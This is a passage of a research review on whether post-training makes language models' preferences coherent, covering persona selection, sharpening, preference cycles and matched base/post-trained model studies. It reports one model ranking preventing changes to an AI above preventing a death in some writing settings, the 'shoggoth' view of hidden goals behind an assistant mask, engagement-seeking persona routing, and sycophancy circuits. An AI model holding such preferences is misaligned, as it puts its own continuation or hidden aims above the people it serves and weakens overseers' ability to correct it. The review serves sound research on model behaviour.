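Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. What they call the operating system view is one extreme, on which the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it runs. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is the other extreme, on which the model has its own goals and plays the assistant as a mask. A router view falls between them. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character engages a given user, so that the system as a whole pursues engagement although no single character wants it.

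If the operating system view is right, a system's coherence depends on how coherent its assistant character is and how reliably that character appears. A router could achieve consistent results while its stated identity and opinions vary from user to user, so it would fail a test of repeat consistency. If the shoggoth view is right, the assistant's stated preferences could be perfectly coherent when tested and still reveal nothing about the underlying goals.

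A coin-flip experiment complicates the simplest version of persona selection. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as the user's, that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. Heads led to one of the model's favourite tasks (working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice), and tails led to one of its least favourite (planning to poison a city's water). The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability, while its base model typically stayed around 50%.

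The result appeared in the user's turn, so selecting a character for the assistant's turn can't by itself explain it. Dumas, in a LessWrong post, suggests that the assistant persona steers the text towards outcomes it likes even outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues offer several readings, including one in which the assistant's traits carry over into every character the model writes. On any of these readings, post-training has done more than select a character for the assistant's turn.

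Other observations favour the simulator picture. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. The paper treats the evidence overall as inconclusive and predicts that far heavier post-training could leave more room for behaviour that does not come from any persona.

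### A cycle made of coherent characters

Suppose that each time someone asks a model to choose between outcomes x and y, it answers as persona k with probability w_k. The model's overall chance of choosing x is then

P(x over y) = Σ w_k P_k(x over y)

where P_k is the chance that persona k would choose x, and the sum runs over all the personas. Now take three personas who never waver. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B.

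With equal weights, the model chooses A over B two times in three, because the first and third personas prefer A. It chooses B over C two times in three because of the first and second personas, and C over A two times in three because of the second and third. The model's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each persona's ranking is coherent. Condorcet described the same problem for voters in the 18th century.

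If post-training moves the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and C beats A with probability 0.2. The cycle is gone, and the model's more likely choice in each pair matches the first persona's ranking. In this example the cycle lasts as long as every persona has less than half the weight. Once one persona has more than half, the option it prefers is the more likely choice in every comparison, whatever the others prefer.

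Whether a base model looks coherent or cyclic also depends on how the test is run. If the model keeps to one character for a whole conversation and answers all three questions within it, its answers never form a cycle. But preference tests normally ask each question in a fresh conversation, which draws a new character each time, so the answers can form a cycle.

The minority personas still affect the results after the cycle has gone. A now beats C 80% of the time, less often than it beats B, although C ranks below B. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted cannot reproduce this pattern. Under that model, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 90% of the time, however large the variances. Pairs that are far apart in the ranking but get unexpectedly close votes would be a sign that several personas are still answering.

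The example depends on assumptions that favour a cycle. Condorcet cycles need a particular pattern of disagreement, and most characters agree that a cure for a disease is better than an asteroid strike. Even if a very large number of characters ranked options at random, majority preferences would form a cycle in only about 9% of sets of three options, a standard result in voting theory. In a real base model, mixing characters may therefore produce few true cycles, and much of the effect may be to lower confidence.

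This explanation also assumes that each character is coherent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about which individuals, if any, exist in a language model, defines a persona as a stable profile that can be interpreted as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. A pattern that can't be interpreted this way doesn't count as a persona, so settling on one persona makes a model more coherent almost by definition. The empirical question is whether base models contain such characters for post-training to select.

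Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, provide some evidence that one network can hold characters that rank tasks differently. They repeatedly asked two post-trained models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, to choose which of two tasks to complete. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they fitted rankings to the choices, with one for the default assistant and one for each of several characters described in the prompt. The rankings of the assistant and an evil character had a correlation of −0.146, so the assistant's preferences were little help in predicting the evil character's.

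The characters still shared some machinery. A simple classifier trained to predict the assistant's preferences from the network's internal activity also weakly predicted the evil character's (a correlation of 0.243). When the researchers pushed the internal activity along the direction this classifier had found, the chance that a character picked the favoured task rose from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters. They looked for underlying preferences common to all the characters and found no clear sign of them, which counts somewhat against the shoggoth view. But a post-trained model played all of these characters on request, and a base model's characters may be less distinct.

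### Sharpening, answer format and new values

Post-training could also make choices more decisive without selecting a persona. Sharpening makes a model's existing probabilities more extreme but does not change which option it favours. For example, cubing the odds turns 2 to 1 (a probability of 2/3) into 8 to 1 (a probability of 8/9). Applied to the equal mixture of three personas, this raises all three probabilities to 8/9 and leaves the cycle in place.

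| | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | Equal weights, odds cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 90% | 89% |
| B over C | 67% | 90% | 89% |
| C over A | 67% | 20% | 89% |
| Average confidence | 67% | 87% | 89% |
| Chance that three separate choices form a cycle | 33% | 17% | 70% |

Measuring confidence alone cannot distinguish selection from sharpening, because both produce almost the same confidence. Cycles distinguish them here only because the equal mixture's favourites form a cycle. Suppose instead that a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Its favourites form a consistent ranking, but single choices still form a cycle 22% of the time. Sharpening these preferences by cubing the odds cuts that to 9%. To detect selection, researchers need to ask each question often enough to establish which option the model favours,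 and then check whether the favourites themselves form cycles.

A model might also become more decisive just by learning the answer format. A base model might compare the options in only a fifth of its replies and otherwise pick a letter at random. If the character it is playing would choose A over B 90% of the time, the model will choose A only 58% of the time. If instruction tuning teaches it to compare the options every time, the figure rises to 90%, even though no preference has changed.

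Post-training might also teach new values, giving the model a ranking that none of its pretrained characters had. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to follow a simulated citizens' assembly, and its stated preferences changed substantially. New values might not be more coherent than the old ones. If the people who judge the model's answers disagree, or reward different things on different topics, training on their judgments could create new cycles in its preferences.

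These accounts make different predictions about a base model that a prompt holds to one fixed character.

| Account | Cycles among favoured options | Confidence | Base model held to one character by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Disappear once one persona has more than half the weight | Rises | Already confident and free of cycles |
| Sharpening | Stay as they were | Rises | Still unsure, since nothing has made its probabilities more extreme |
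| Learning the answer format | Stay as they were, though cycles caused by noise become rarer | Rises from near 50% | Still near 50%, unless the prompt also teaches the format |
| New values | May appear or disappear | May rise or fall | Perhaps coherent, but no character reproduces the post-trained ranking |

Several of these could be true at once, and different stages of post-training may work in different ways.

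### Testing the rival accounts on base models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested something close to sharpening on seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a short description of a person, a situation and a choice between "A" and "B", preceded by four worked examples. The examples helped base models with the answer format. Then they changed one of 57 attributes, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's log odds of answering "A" moved. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B.)

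Sharpening multiplies every log odds by the same number, so it should also multiply the effect of every attribute by that number. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fitting a single multiplier for each step of training and checking how well it predicted the effects after that step. In the three model families with separate stages, the multiplier described instruction tuning badly, leaving 63% to 97% of the error that comes from assuming no change. For the DPO step, it left only 22% to 31%. In OLMo 3, instruction tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Instruction tuning therefore changed the sizes of the effects relative to one another, while DPO mostly scaled them by a common factor.

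A single multiplier approximates small changes more easily than large ones, which could make DPO look closer to uniform scaling than it is. This is less of a concern for OLMo 3, because its two stages changed the effects by similar amounts. The test also compares answers to the same question under two descriptions, so it can't detect anything that training adds equally to both. DPO could shift a question's answer by the same amount for every character, even reversing the favoured option, and the change would still look like uniform scaling.

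The same experiment complicates the idea that post-training selects one persona. If post-training simply fixed a model on one character, descriptions of other people should affect it less. Across the seven pairs, the average effect of these descriptions after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, and in a separate comparison with human surveys the trained version was always more responsive. An assistant that plays roles well on request would behave this way, but then part of the character that post-training selects is a willingness to take on other characters.

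There is less evidence on whether one fixed character makes a base model consistent. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) assigned characters to models by prompt and scored their open-ended replies sentence by sentence. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.60 out of 1 for internal consistency, against 0.71 to 0.75 for GPT models and Claude, and tuned models beat their base counterparts on every measure of staying in character. Persona selection predicts that a base model held to one character should already be consistent, so these results count against it if taken at face value. However, the base models also produced fewer valid replies, so the gap may reflect trouble following instructions. Telling a base model to act as someone is also an odd way to hold it to a character, since the Reddit threads and chats that break off at a speaker's name, from the earlier study of simulated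 users, are closer to what it has learned to continue.

*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) tested whether adding a character to the prompt made models' answers to personality questionnaires more consistent when the prompt's form changed. It helped little, if at all, and the most detailed characters were among the least consistent. The study used old models and measured questionnaire answers rather than pairwise choices.

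None of these three studies tested for cycles. A better test would give a base model a document with one clearly described character, add worked examples to teach the format, and ask for the same few hundred comparisons with and without the character. If adding the character removed cycles that remained with the examples alone, the result would directly support persona selection, and sharpening could not explain it.

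### How concentrated the assistant persona is

If post-training raises coherence by selecting one persona, the gain depends on how much weight the assistant persona has and how well it keeps that weight as the conversation changes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the persona inside three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to act as one of 275 characters, such as an editor or a ghost, and asked it 240 questions designed to bring out differences. They averaged the network's internal activity over each character's replies to get a vector for that character, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

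The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from bards, ghosts and hermits at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. The default assistant was near the consultants' end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme character. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the way in from either extreme. The main direction closely matched the Assistant Axis, which the researchers defined as the difference between the default assistant and the average of the other characters.

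The axis seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues passed the same replies through the base version of Gemma 2, the main directions were almost identical to those in the post-trained model. This is limited evidence, because the base model was reading text that the post-trained model had written. In a more convincing check, they steered two base models along the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steered towards the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Post-training seems to have reused a direction for helpful human professionals and later attached the idea of being an AI to it.

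Pushing a post-trained model away from the assistant end weakens its identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. The researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of subject. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it. The latest user message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, which suggests that the persona is largely selected afresh at each turn. The mixture weights w_k therefore depend on the prompt, so a model's identity can be stable when it writes code and less stable when it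 talks with a distressed user.

How far a model can move along the axis matters for safety. Prompts that assigned a harmful character produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the character. When the researchers kept the internal activity of Qwen and Llama from falling below its usual level on the axis, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and the models' scores on ability tests did not drop. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant region. However, a model could drift some way along the axis and still give the same answers to questions about its values, because position on the axis is not a probability.

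In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make pairwise choices under five conditions: with no context, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length before choosing. One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. Another compared 50 outcomes, similar to those Mazeika and colleagues used, and asked about every pair 20 times under each condition. The published data contain over 1.2 million choices.

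The rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the correlation would be high even if the persona changed a lot, because almost any character would rank saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above being in debt. Agreement was lower within a single subject. For Qwen, the rankings of outcomes about human life in two of the settings had a correlation of only 0.42.

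Trhlik and colleagues report that 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one pair of settings, but five settings make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to count. Only 21.9% of individual comparisons showed a significant change, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50. Exchange rates between outcomes, meaning the ratios of their fitted values, moved more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other settings.

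Random variation does not explain this. In the country experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37% of the tests, compared with 10% for rewording the questions and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Mazeika and colleagues found stable rankings when they tested rewording and similar surface changes, which is compatible with rankings shifting when the setting changes.

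A persona account would explain the shifts as changes in how much weight the model gives each persona, since a school essay and a Reddit post call for different writers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have been guessing what the user wanted, as a ghostwriter chooses differently for each client without any change of values. They suggest that the effect comes from pretraining rather than post-training because it appears in models from three countries with different designs. But all five models were post-trained, so the experiment can't establish that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least. If that pattern held in a larger sample, more capable models would have more coherent preferences within any one setting, but their preferences would change more between settings.

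## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

If a base model and a post-trained version made from it (a matched pair) differ in consistency, size can't be the reason. Two papers from 2024 compared matched pairs and reached opposite conclusions. One found that instruction tuning made models more consistent, mainly on questions about facts and general knowledge, and the other found that base models were more consistent on questions about values. Two papers from September 2026 examined the internals of matched pairs to study how models represent facts and how they react to a user's opinion. All four papers study stability under rephrasing or something close to it, and none tests whether a model's preferences form cycles or whether it describes itself consistently.

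### Facts in different words

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compares Meta's 2023 base model LLaMA-7B with ten copies of it, each instruction-tuned on a different dataset. One dataset contained instructions written by Databricks employees, another contained conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and several contained examples generated by OpenAI's models. Another team had trained all ten copies with the same formatting, so they differ mainly in their tuning data. Fierro and colleagues expected instruction tuning to improve consistency because instruction datasets express the same request in many different ways.

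The researchers used three kinds of test. On MMLU, they asked the questions with three differently worded instructions and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. To test consistency on facts, they had each model complete sentences such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from" about the same person, and counted how often the top answer matched. Then they trained every model, including LLaMA-7B, on four classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They checked whether each model kept its classification when the input was reworded and changed it when the input was negated.

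| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned copies | Copies that beat LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in MMLU accuracy between instructions (points, lower is better) | 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 10 |
| Same answer to a reworded fact | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% | 8 |
| Same classification after rewording | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% | 10 |
| Changed classification after negation | 42.3% | 42.8% to 51.9% | 10 |

The direction is clear, but most of the gains are small. LLaMA-7B's score on reworded facts had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across prompts, and only six post-trained copies beat its score by more than that. The gap in MMLU accuracy between two instructions is also a weak measure of consistency, because a model that got a different 40% of the questions right under each instruction would have a gap of zero.

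The classification tests are more convincing. LLaMA-7B and its tuned copies had the same training on each task beforehand, so a base model's trouble with the answer format is unlikely to explain the difference. On the other tests, the prompts differed because LLaMA-7B completed text that opened with phrases like "Everyone knows that", while the tuned copies were given a chat message asking them to finish the sentence.

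Other matched pairs gave mixed results. After instruction tuning, T5-XL's agreement across rewordings of the same fact rose from 75.5% to 80.1%, while Falcon-7B's fell from 76.2% to 72.2%. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may have suited Falcon badly.

They explain the gains using Geva and colleagues' earlier account of how a network recalls facts. When a network reads "Chopin was born in", it gathers related information (Poland, piano, composer) into its internal state for the name. It passes the relation, "born in", to the last word, and later attention layers, which move information between words, extract the fact that fits. If the information about Chopin is rich enough, different wordings should all lead to the same answer.

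To test the gathering step, the researchers found the 50 vocabulary items closest to the internal state for the subject's name and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages mentioning that subject. The share was lower for LLaMA-7B than for any of its tuned copies. They found no evidence that tuning improved how the network represents the relation. To test extraction, they counted how often the attention layers' top candidate already matched the final answer. Tuned copies with higher extraction rates gave more consistent answers when facts were reworded, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 in several middle layers, but LLaMA-7B also had one of the highest extraction rates.

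The researchers conclude that instruction tuning enriches recall, and that consistency improves unless the tuning also damages extraction. This explanation fits the measurements, but it has to attribute inconsistency to poor recall in LLaMA-7B and to poor extraction in some tuned versions, such as the one trained on the OpenAssistant dataset. The researchers did not alter either step to see whether consistency changed. Better recall should also make answers more accurate, yet accuracy on the same facts hardly changed, from 71.8% in LLaMA-7B to between 69.6% and 73.6% in the tuned versions.

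### Values in different words

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found the reverse in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They had GPT-4 write more than 8,000 questions, counting translations, on over 300 topics relevant to the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The topics included controversial ones, such as abortion, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. Their main comparisons of base and post-trained models used Llama 2 and Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters and Yi at 34 billion.

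They read the probability that the model assigned to each option, rather than sampling answers, and converted it into support for or opposition to the topic. Paraphrase inconsistency is how much these probabilities differ between rewordings of one question, and topic inconsistency is how much they differ between separate questions on one topic. Both measures are 0 when the probabilities never change and have a maximum of about 0.46 when there are two possible positions.

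The table gives topic inconsistency for Llama 3 70B and for 84 American participants, on US topics in English.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The post-trained model was about 60% more inconsistent than the base model on average, and its inconsistency varied more by topic. It had an inconsistency score of 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. The human inconsistency scores are probably too high, because participants could only answer yes or no, so a slight change of mind counted as a complete reversal.

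Part of the contrast between topics comes from the questions. The five on euthanasia ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether people should have the right to decide how they die, whether it should be legal, whether it could be misused and whether legalisation could lead to a slippery slope. Someone can sincerely answer yes to all five, but the method would count the last two answers as opposition and the others as support. For all four questions on women's rights, such as whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, the method counts a yes as support.

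A model that said yes to everything would therefore score 0 on women's rights and about 0.45 on euthanasia, which is close to what the post-trained Llama 3 did. Moore and colleagues found that models lean towards yes. But the models' overall consistency changed little when the researchers kept only the questions on which yes means support, so the bias can't account for the whole result. High topic inconsistency also doesn't show that a model's views are contradictory. A person might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally, and the researchers expected topic consistency to be lower than paraphrase consistency for this kind of reason.

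Paraphrases are a fairer test, because rewording a question should never change the answer. On this test, the post-trained Llama 3 appears to have been more consistent than its base model. One sentence in the paper describes it as about 33% "less" paraphrase consistent, but the same sentence contrasts it with the other chat models, which were more inconsistent than their base versions, and a figure caption names Llama 3 as the exception. The contrast only makes sense if the researchers meant about 33% less *inconsistent*. The claim that base models are more consistent therefore rests mostly on topic consistency, since the paraphrase results differ between model families.

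Leading chat models now usually give the same moral verdict when a scenario is reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the comparison included only chat models, so the results don't show how much of this consistency came from post-training.

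### Consistency through indifference

A model that gives every option a 50% chance on every question gets a perfect consistency score on the measure that Moore and colleagues used. They chose this measure to distinguish a model that is equally unsure each time from one that is certain of opposite answers at different times. But this means a base model could look consistent because it doesn't strongly favour any option.

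The invented numbers below show how far this could go. Suppose a base model answers four questions on a topic that divides it and four on a topic where it leans one way. Post-training then sharpens its answers by multiplying every log odds by seven. (The inconsistency scores use the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in natural logarithms, which reproduces the paper's maximum of 0.46.)

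| Topic and model | Probability of supporting the topic on each question | Topic inconsistency | Chance that two sampled answers to one question agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided topic, base | 60%, 60%, 40%, 40% | 0.07 | 52% |
| Divided topic, sharpened | 94%, 94%, 6%, 6% | 0.37 | 90% |
| One-sided topic, base | 70%, 70%, 90%, 90% | 0.09 | 70% |
| One-sided topic, sharpened | 99.7%, 99.7%, 100%, 100% | 0.02 | over 99% |

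Sharpening alone gives a pattern much like the one in Llama 3. The base model has similar, low scores on both topics, while the post-trained model has a very low score on one and a high score on the other. I chose the multiplier of seven for illustration. It is large, and the paper doesn't establish that sharpening occurred. The example shows why "base models are more consistent" can be true on one measure and false on another. When asked the same question twice on the divided topic, the base model gives conflicting answers nearly half the time. Sharpening makes its repeat consistency much better and its topic consistency much worse.

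The same measure would also overstate the consistency of a base model whose characters disagree, because their opposing answers average out to an even split. Persona selection would then appear to reduce consistency, because the selected character has definite views that don't all fall on the same side of the topic.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured how much models' answer probabilities moved when multiple-choice questions about causes were reworded. The probabilities moved least in some models with pretraining only, and most in Dolly, a family of instruction-tuned models. But for almost every model, the ranking of the options after rewording had little to do with the ranking before (an average correlation below 0.2). The exception was the base model Qwen-7B, whose probabilities moved a good deal while its ranking stayed largely the same (a correlation above 0.7). One would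 expect small movements and an unstable ranking from a model that spreads its probability almost evenly, so the results hint that indifference matters in practice. The less steady models included larger ones as well as instruction-tuned ones, so post-training alone can't explain the pattern.

### Beliefs read from internal states

Researchers can examine a base model's internal states instead of asking it questions. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) did this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* for 12 instruction-tuned models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and for their 12 base versions. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict from the internal states whether a statement was true, false or neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and the "neither"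 statements used invented names.

A statement counts as a belief if the classifier labels it true. A belief is stable if it holds up when the model is given other statements that it doesn't reject. For example, a model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" without rejecting "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes the first belief fragile. The model is given sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is another statement that the model doesn't reject. The stability of P is the share of such statements x for which P's estimated probability stays above a threshold.

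The probabilities for x, P and "Given x, P" also have to fit together. For instance, in the logic the researchers use, "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be false than P is on its own. Almost no set of three probabilities met all the conditions exactly, and the highest rate for any post-trained model on any subject was 0.21%. But the violations were mostly small. The adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was typically 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

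The base models were slightly further from coherence than their post-trained versions, and their distances varied more between models. Cities were again the easiest subject. This suggests that a rough coherence among factual beliefs exists before post-training. Some of it could come from the method, though, because the researchers trained the classifier for "Given x, P" on labels that follow the same logic they later used to test coherence. A simpler kind of classifier found larger departures from coherence. The test also compares only two statements at a time, so a model could pass it and still hold a larger set of beliefs that can't all be true together.

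On statements that both versions believed, the post-trained model was more stable than its base version in 28 of 36 comparisons (12 models on three subjects). The size of the change varied widely, and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B was considerably more stable on cities than its tuned version. Among the tuned models, stability was not consistently related to the number of parameters or layers. Dies and colleagues point out that higher stability isn't always better, since a model that kept a false belief against all evidence would score highly.

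To test whether stability predicts behaviour, they also paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model on each belief three times, as a disagreeing user might. In the post-trained models, the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 cases, although most of the individual differences were not clearly distinguishable from zero. In the base models, the differences clustered around zero. The researchers don't treat this as evidence against their measure, because base models aren't trained for conversation and received the challenges as a plain transcript.

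### Opinions that users bring

Post-training might make a model's answers more consistent when a question is reworded but less consistent when a different user asks it. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) located some of the model components responsible for sycophancy, the tendency to adjust answers to please the user. They gave post-trained models multiple-choice science questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user ("I believe the answer is (B)"). They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it. For 32.8% of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B reliably answered correctly, at least one wrong opinion could change its answer.

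The researchers then took the run with the opinion and replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its output from the plain run. If this restored the correct answer, that head had been carrying the opinion. The heads carrying the opinion were mostly a small set in the earlier layers, while other heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Replacing the output of four early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

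Most of these heads already existed in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the same analysis of both versions, seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same, as were nine of the ten strongest late heads. The late heads had almost the same average effect in the base model (0.117) as after post-training (0.118), on a scale where 1 means that replacing one head's output fully restores the original answer. The ten early heads that were strongest after post-training had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the strongest heads in the post-trained model exaggerates this kind of gap, but the late heads were chosen in the same way and showed almost none. A comparison across all the early heads also found larger effects after post-training, with a slope of 1.33.

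Stronger opinion-carrying heads could lower consistency across users. Suppose 100 people ask a question whose answer is helium. Sixty give no opinion, 20 suggest hydrogen and 20 suggest neon. A model that always adopts the user's suggestion gives three different answers, and two users picked at random get the same one less than half the time. A test that repeats the same prompt would still find perfect consistency, because the model would give each user the same answer on every run.

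Chen and colleagues did not measure consistency across users, so this last step is an inference. They compared only one base model with its post-trained version, on questions where both could be swayed. The comparison shows how strongly the heads act on those questions, not how often each version is swayed. The effect could also extend to questions with a slant, such as whether euthanasia "could be misused", if a model treats the wording as a sign of what the user thinks. That would help to explain the euthanasia result, but nobody has tested it on these heads.

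### How to put a question to a base model

Chat-style questions put base models at a disadvantage that is hard to remove. A chat system uses markers to show who is speaking, and post-training teaches the model what they mean. The word "I" is also a problem. In a chat, "I believe the answer is (B)" is the user's opinion, and the assistant can disagree. A base model treats it as a line in a document whose author may well repeat it next. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the sentence to "The answer is (B)" for both versions of Llama, but kept the chat markers for the post-trained one.

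Researchers have tried several ways around the problem, each with a cost.

| Approach | Used by | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Give each model the prompts that suit it | Fierro and colleagues | A difference between models may be a difference between prompts |
| Add a worked example that shows the answer format | Moore and colleagues | The example may bias the answers, and doesn't establish who is answering |
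| Train both models on the task first | Fierro and colleagues, for classification | The base model is no longer a base model |
| Read internal states | Dies and colleagues | Results depend on the classifier, and may not match what the model would say |

Moore and colleagues gave their base models the worked example "Is this a question?", answered "yes". It shows a model how to choose between lettered options, but not whether the person choosing is a politician, a priest or a survey respondent. This matters little for factual questions, because the opening "Everyone knows that" calls for the accepted answer whoever is writing. Questions about euthanasia have no equally neutral opening, because any phrase that specifies the speaker also influences the opinion.

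Another option is to give both models the same prompts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B this way, using the same scenarios and the same GPT-4o judge to examine how their values shift with framing and pressure. It describes the comparison as preliminary because it covers only one model family. Identical prompts remove one confound, but a prompt written for an assistant still works differently on a base model, which has not been trained to act as one.

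### What is established and what is conjecture

The matched pairs show that post-training can raise or lower consistency when model size stays the same. The evidence for a gain is strongest on factual and classification tasks in models of about 7 billion parameters, where the improvement is usually a few points and varies with the tuning data. The evidence for a loss is strongest for topic consistency on controversial questions, but it depends on a measure that gives indifferent answers higher scores and counts some compatible opinions as conflicting.

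In the 2024 papers, Fierro and colleagues mostly studied small models with instruction tuning alone, while Moore and colleagues studied large chat models, some of which had also been through preference tuning. The opposite conclusions could therefore also come from differences in model size or type of post-training. Moore and colleagues could not check for an effect of size because their smaller models had trouble with the answer format, and they could not trace the cause to the tuning data because the developers had not released it.

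Indifference may explain the base models' advantage on values, and sharpening may explain the uneven scores after post-training, but both explanations are still conjectures. Researchers could test them by recording which position each version favours on every question, and how strongly. If the two versions favour the same positions, the apparent loss of consistency is mostly a gain in confidence. If they favour different positions, post-training has changed the model's views, and researchers would then need to check whether the new views fit together better than the old ones.

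## A test that varies size, reasoning and post-training

In June 2026, Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model configurations for preference coherence, which the studies of matched pairs did not measure. The configurations include three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, six models with reasoning both off and on, and one base model alongside its post-trained version. The base model scored 10.1% and the post-trained version 79.5%. The researchers take this gap as strong support for persona selection, but they scored the two versions differently, which could account for much of it.

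### A ladder of outcomes

The test builds on the idea that a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A gets better. The researchers took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variants of each, making a seven-rung ladder with the original in the middle. In one ladder, the middle rung is a person being happy for ten minutes, the bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top rung is a happiness so intense that the person laughs or cries.

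Many outcomes don't allow this. The researchers left out sums of money, where only the number would change, one-off policy decisions such as abolishing the Electoral College, and outcomes with no agreed better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus. They then used GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders. For each ladder, the model had to pick the better rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons, judge whether each step changed only the intended property, and put the seven shuffled rungs in the right order. One hundred ladders remained after all three checks. The check on single steps was lenient, since 115 ladders stayed in with inconclusive results and only 9 passed outright. The researchers concede that some neighbouring rungs may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

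Each model then compared every rung of every ladder with the same 30 alternatives. It answered each pair 20 times, ten in each order, which makes 4,200 questions per ladder and about 420,000 per model. The win rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the rung. The seven win rates for one ladder and one alternative form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next, and a model's score is the share of its curves that pass.

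One of the alternatives is saving an alligator from death. When the post-trained GLM-4.5 chose between this and rungs of the happiness ladder, it became less likely to choose the person's happiness when that happiness grew more intense from the third rung to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

A fall can produce a cycle, as when a model picks the third rung over the alligator, the alligator over the fourth rung, and the fourth rung over the third. In direct comparisons, the models ranked the rungs with an average accuracy of 97.3%. But a fall from 90% to 80% is not a cycle, because the model still prefers both rungs to the alligator. Such a fall can also fit a single ranking. In the Thurstonian model, if the alligator has an average value of 0 and a variance of 0.5, one rung has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and the next rung has an average of 1.2 and a variance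 of 1.5, the predicted win rate falls from 84% to 80%. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that 40% of the curves contain cycles.

### Size, with reasoning off and on

The GPT-5.4 models let the researchers vary size and reasoning together.

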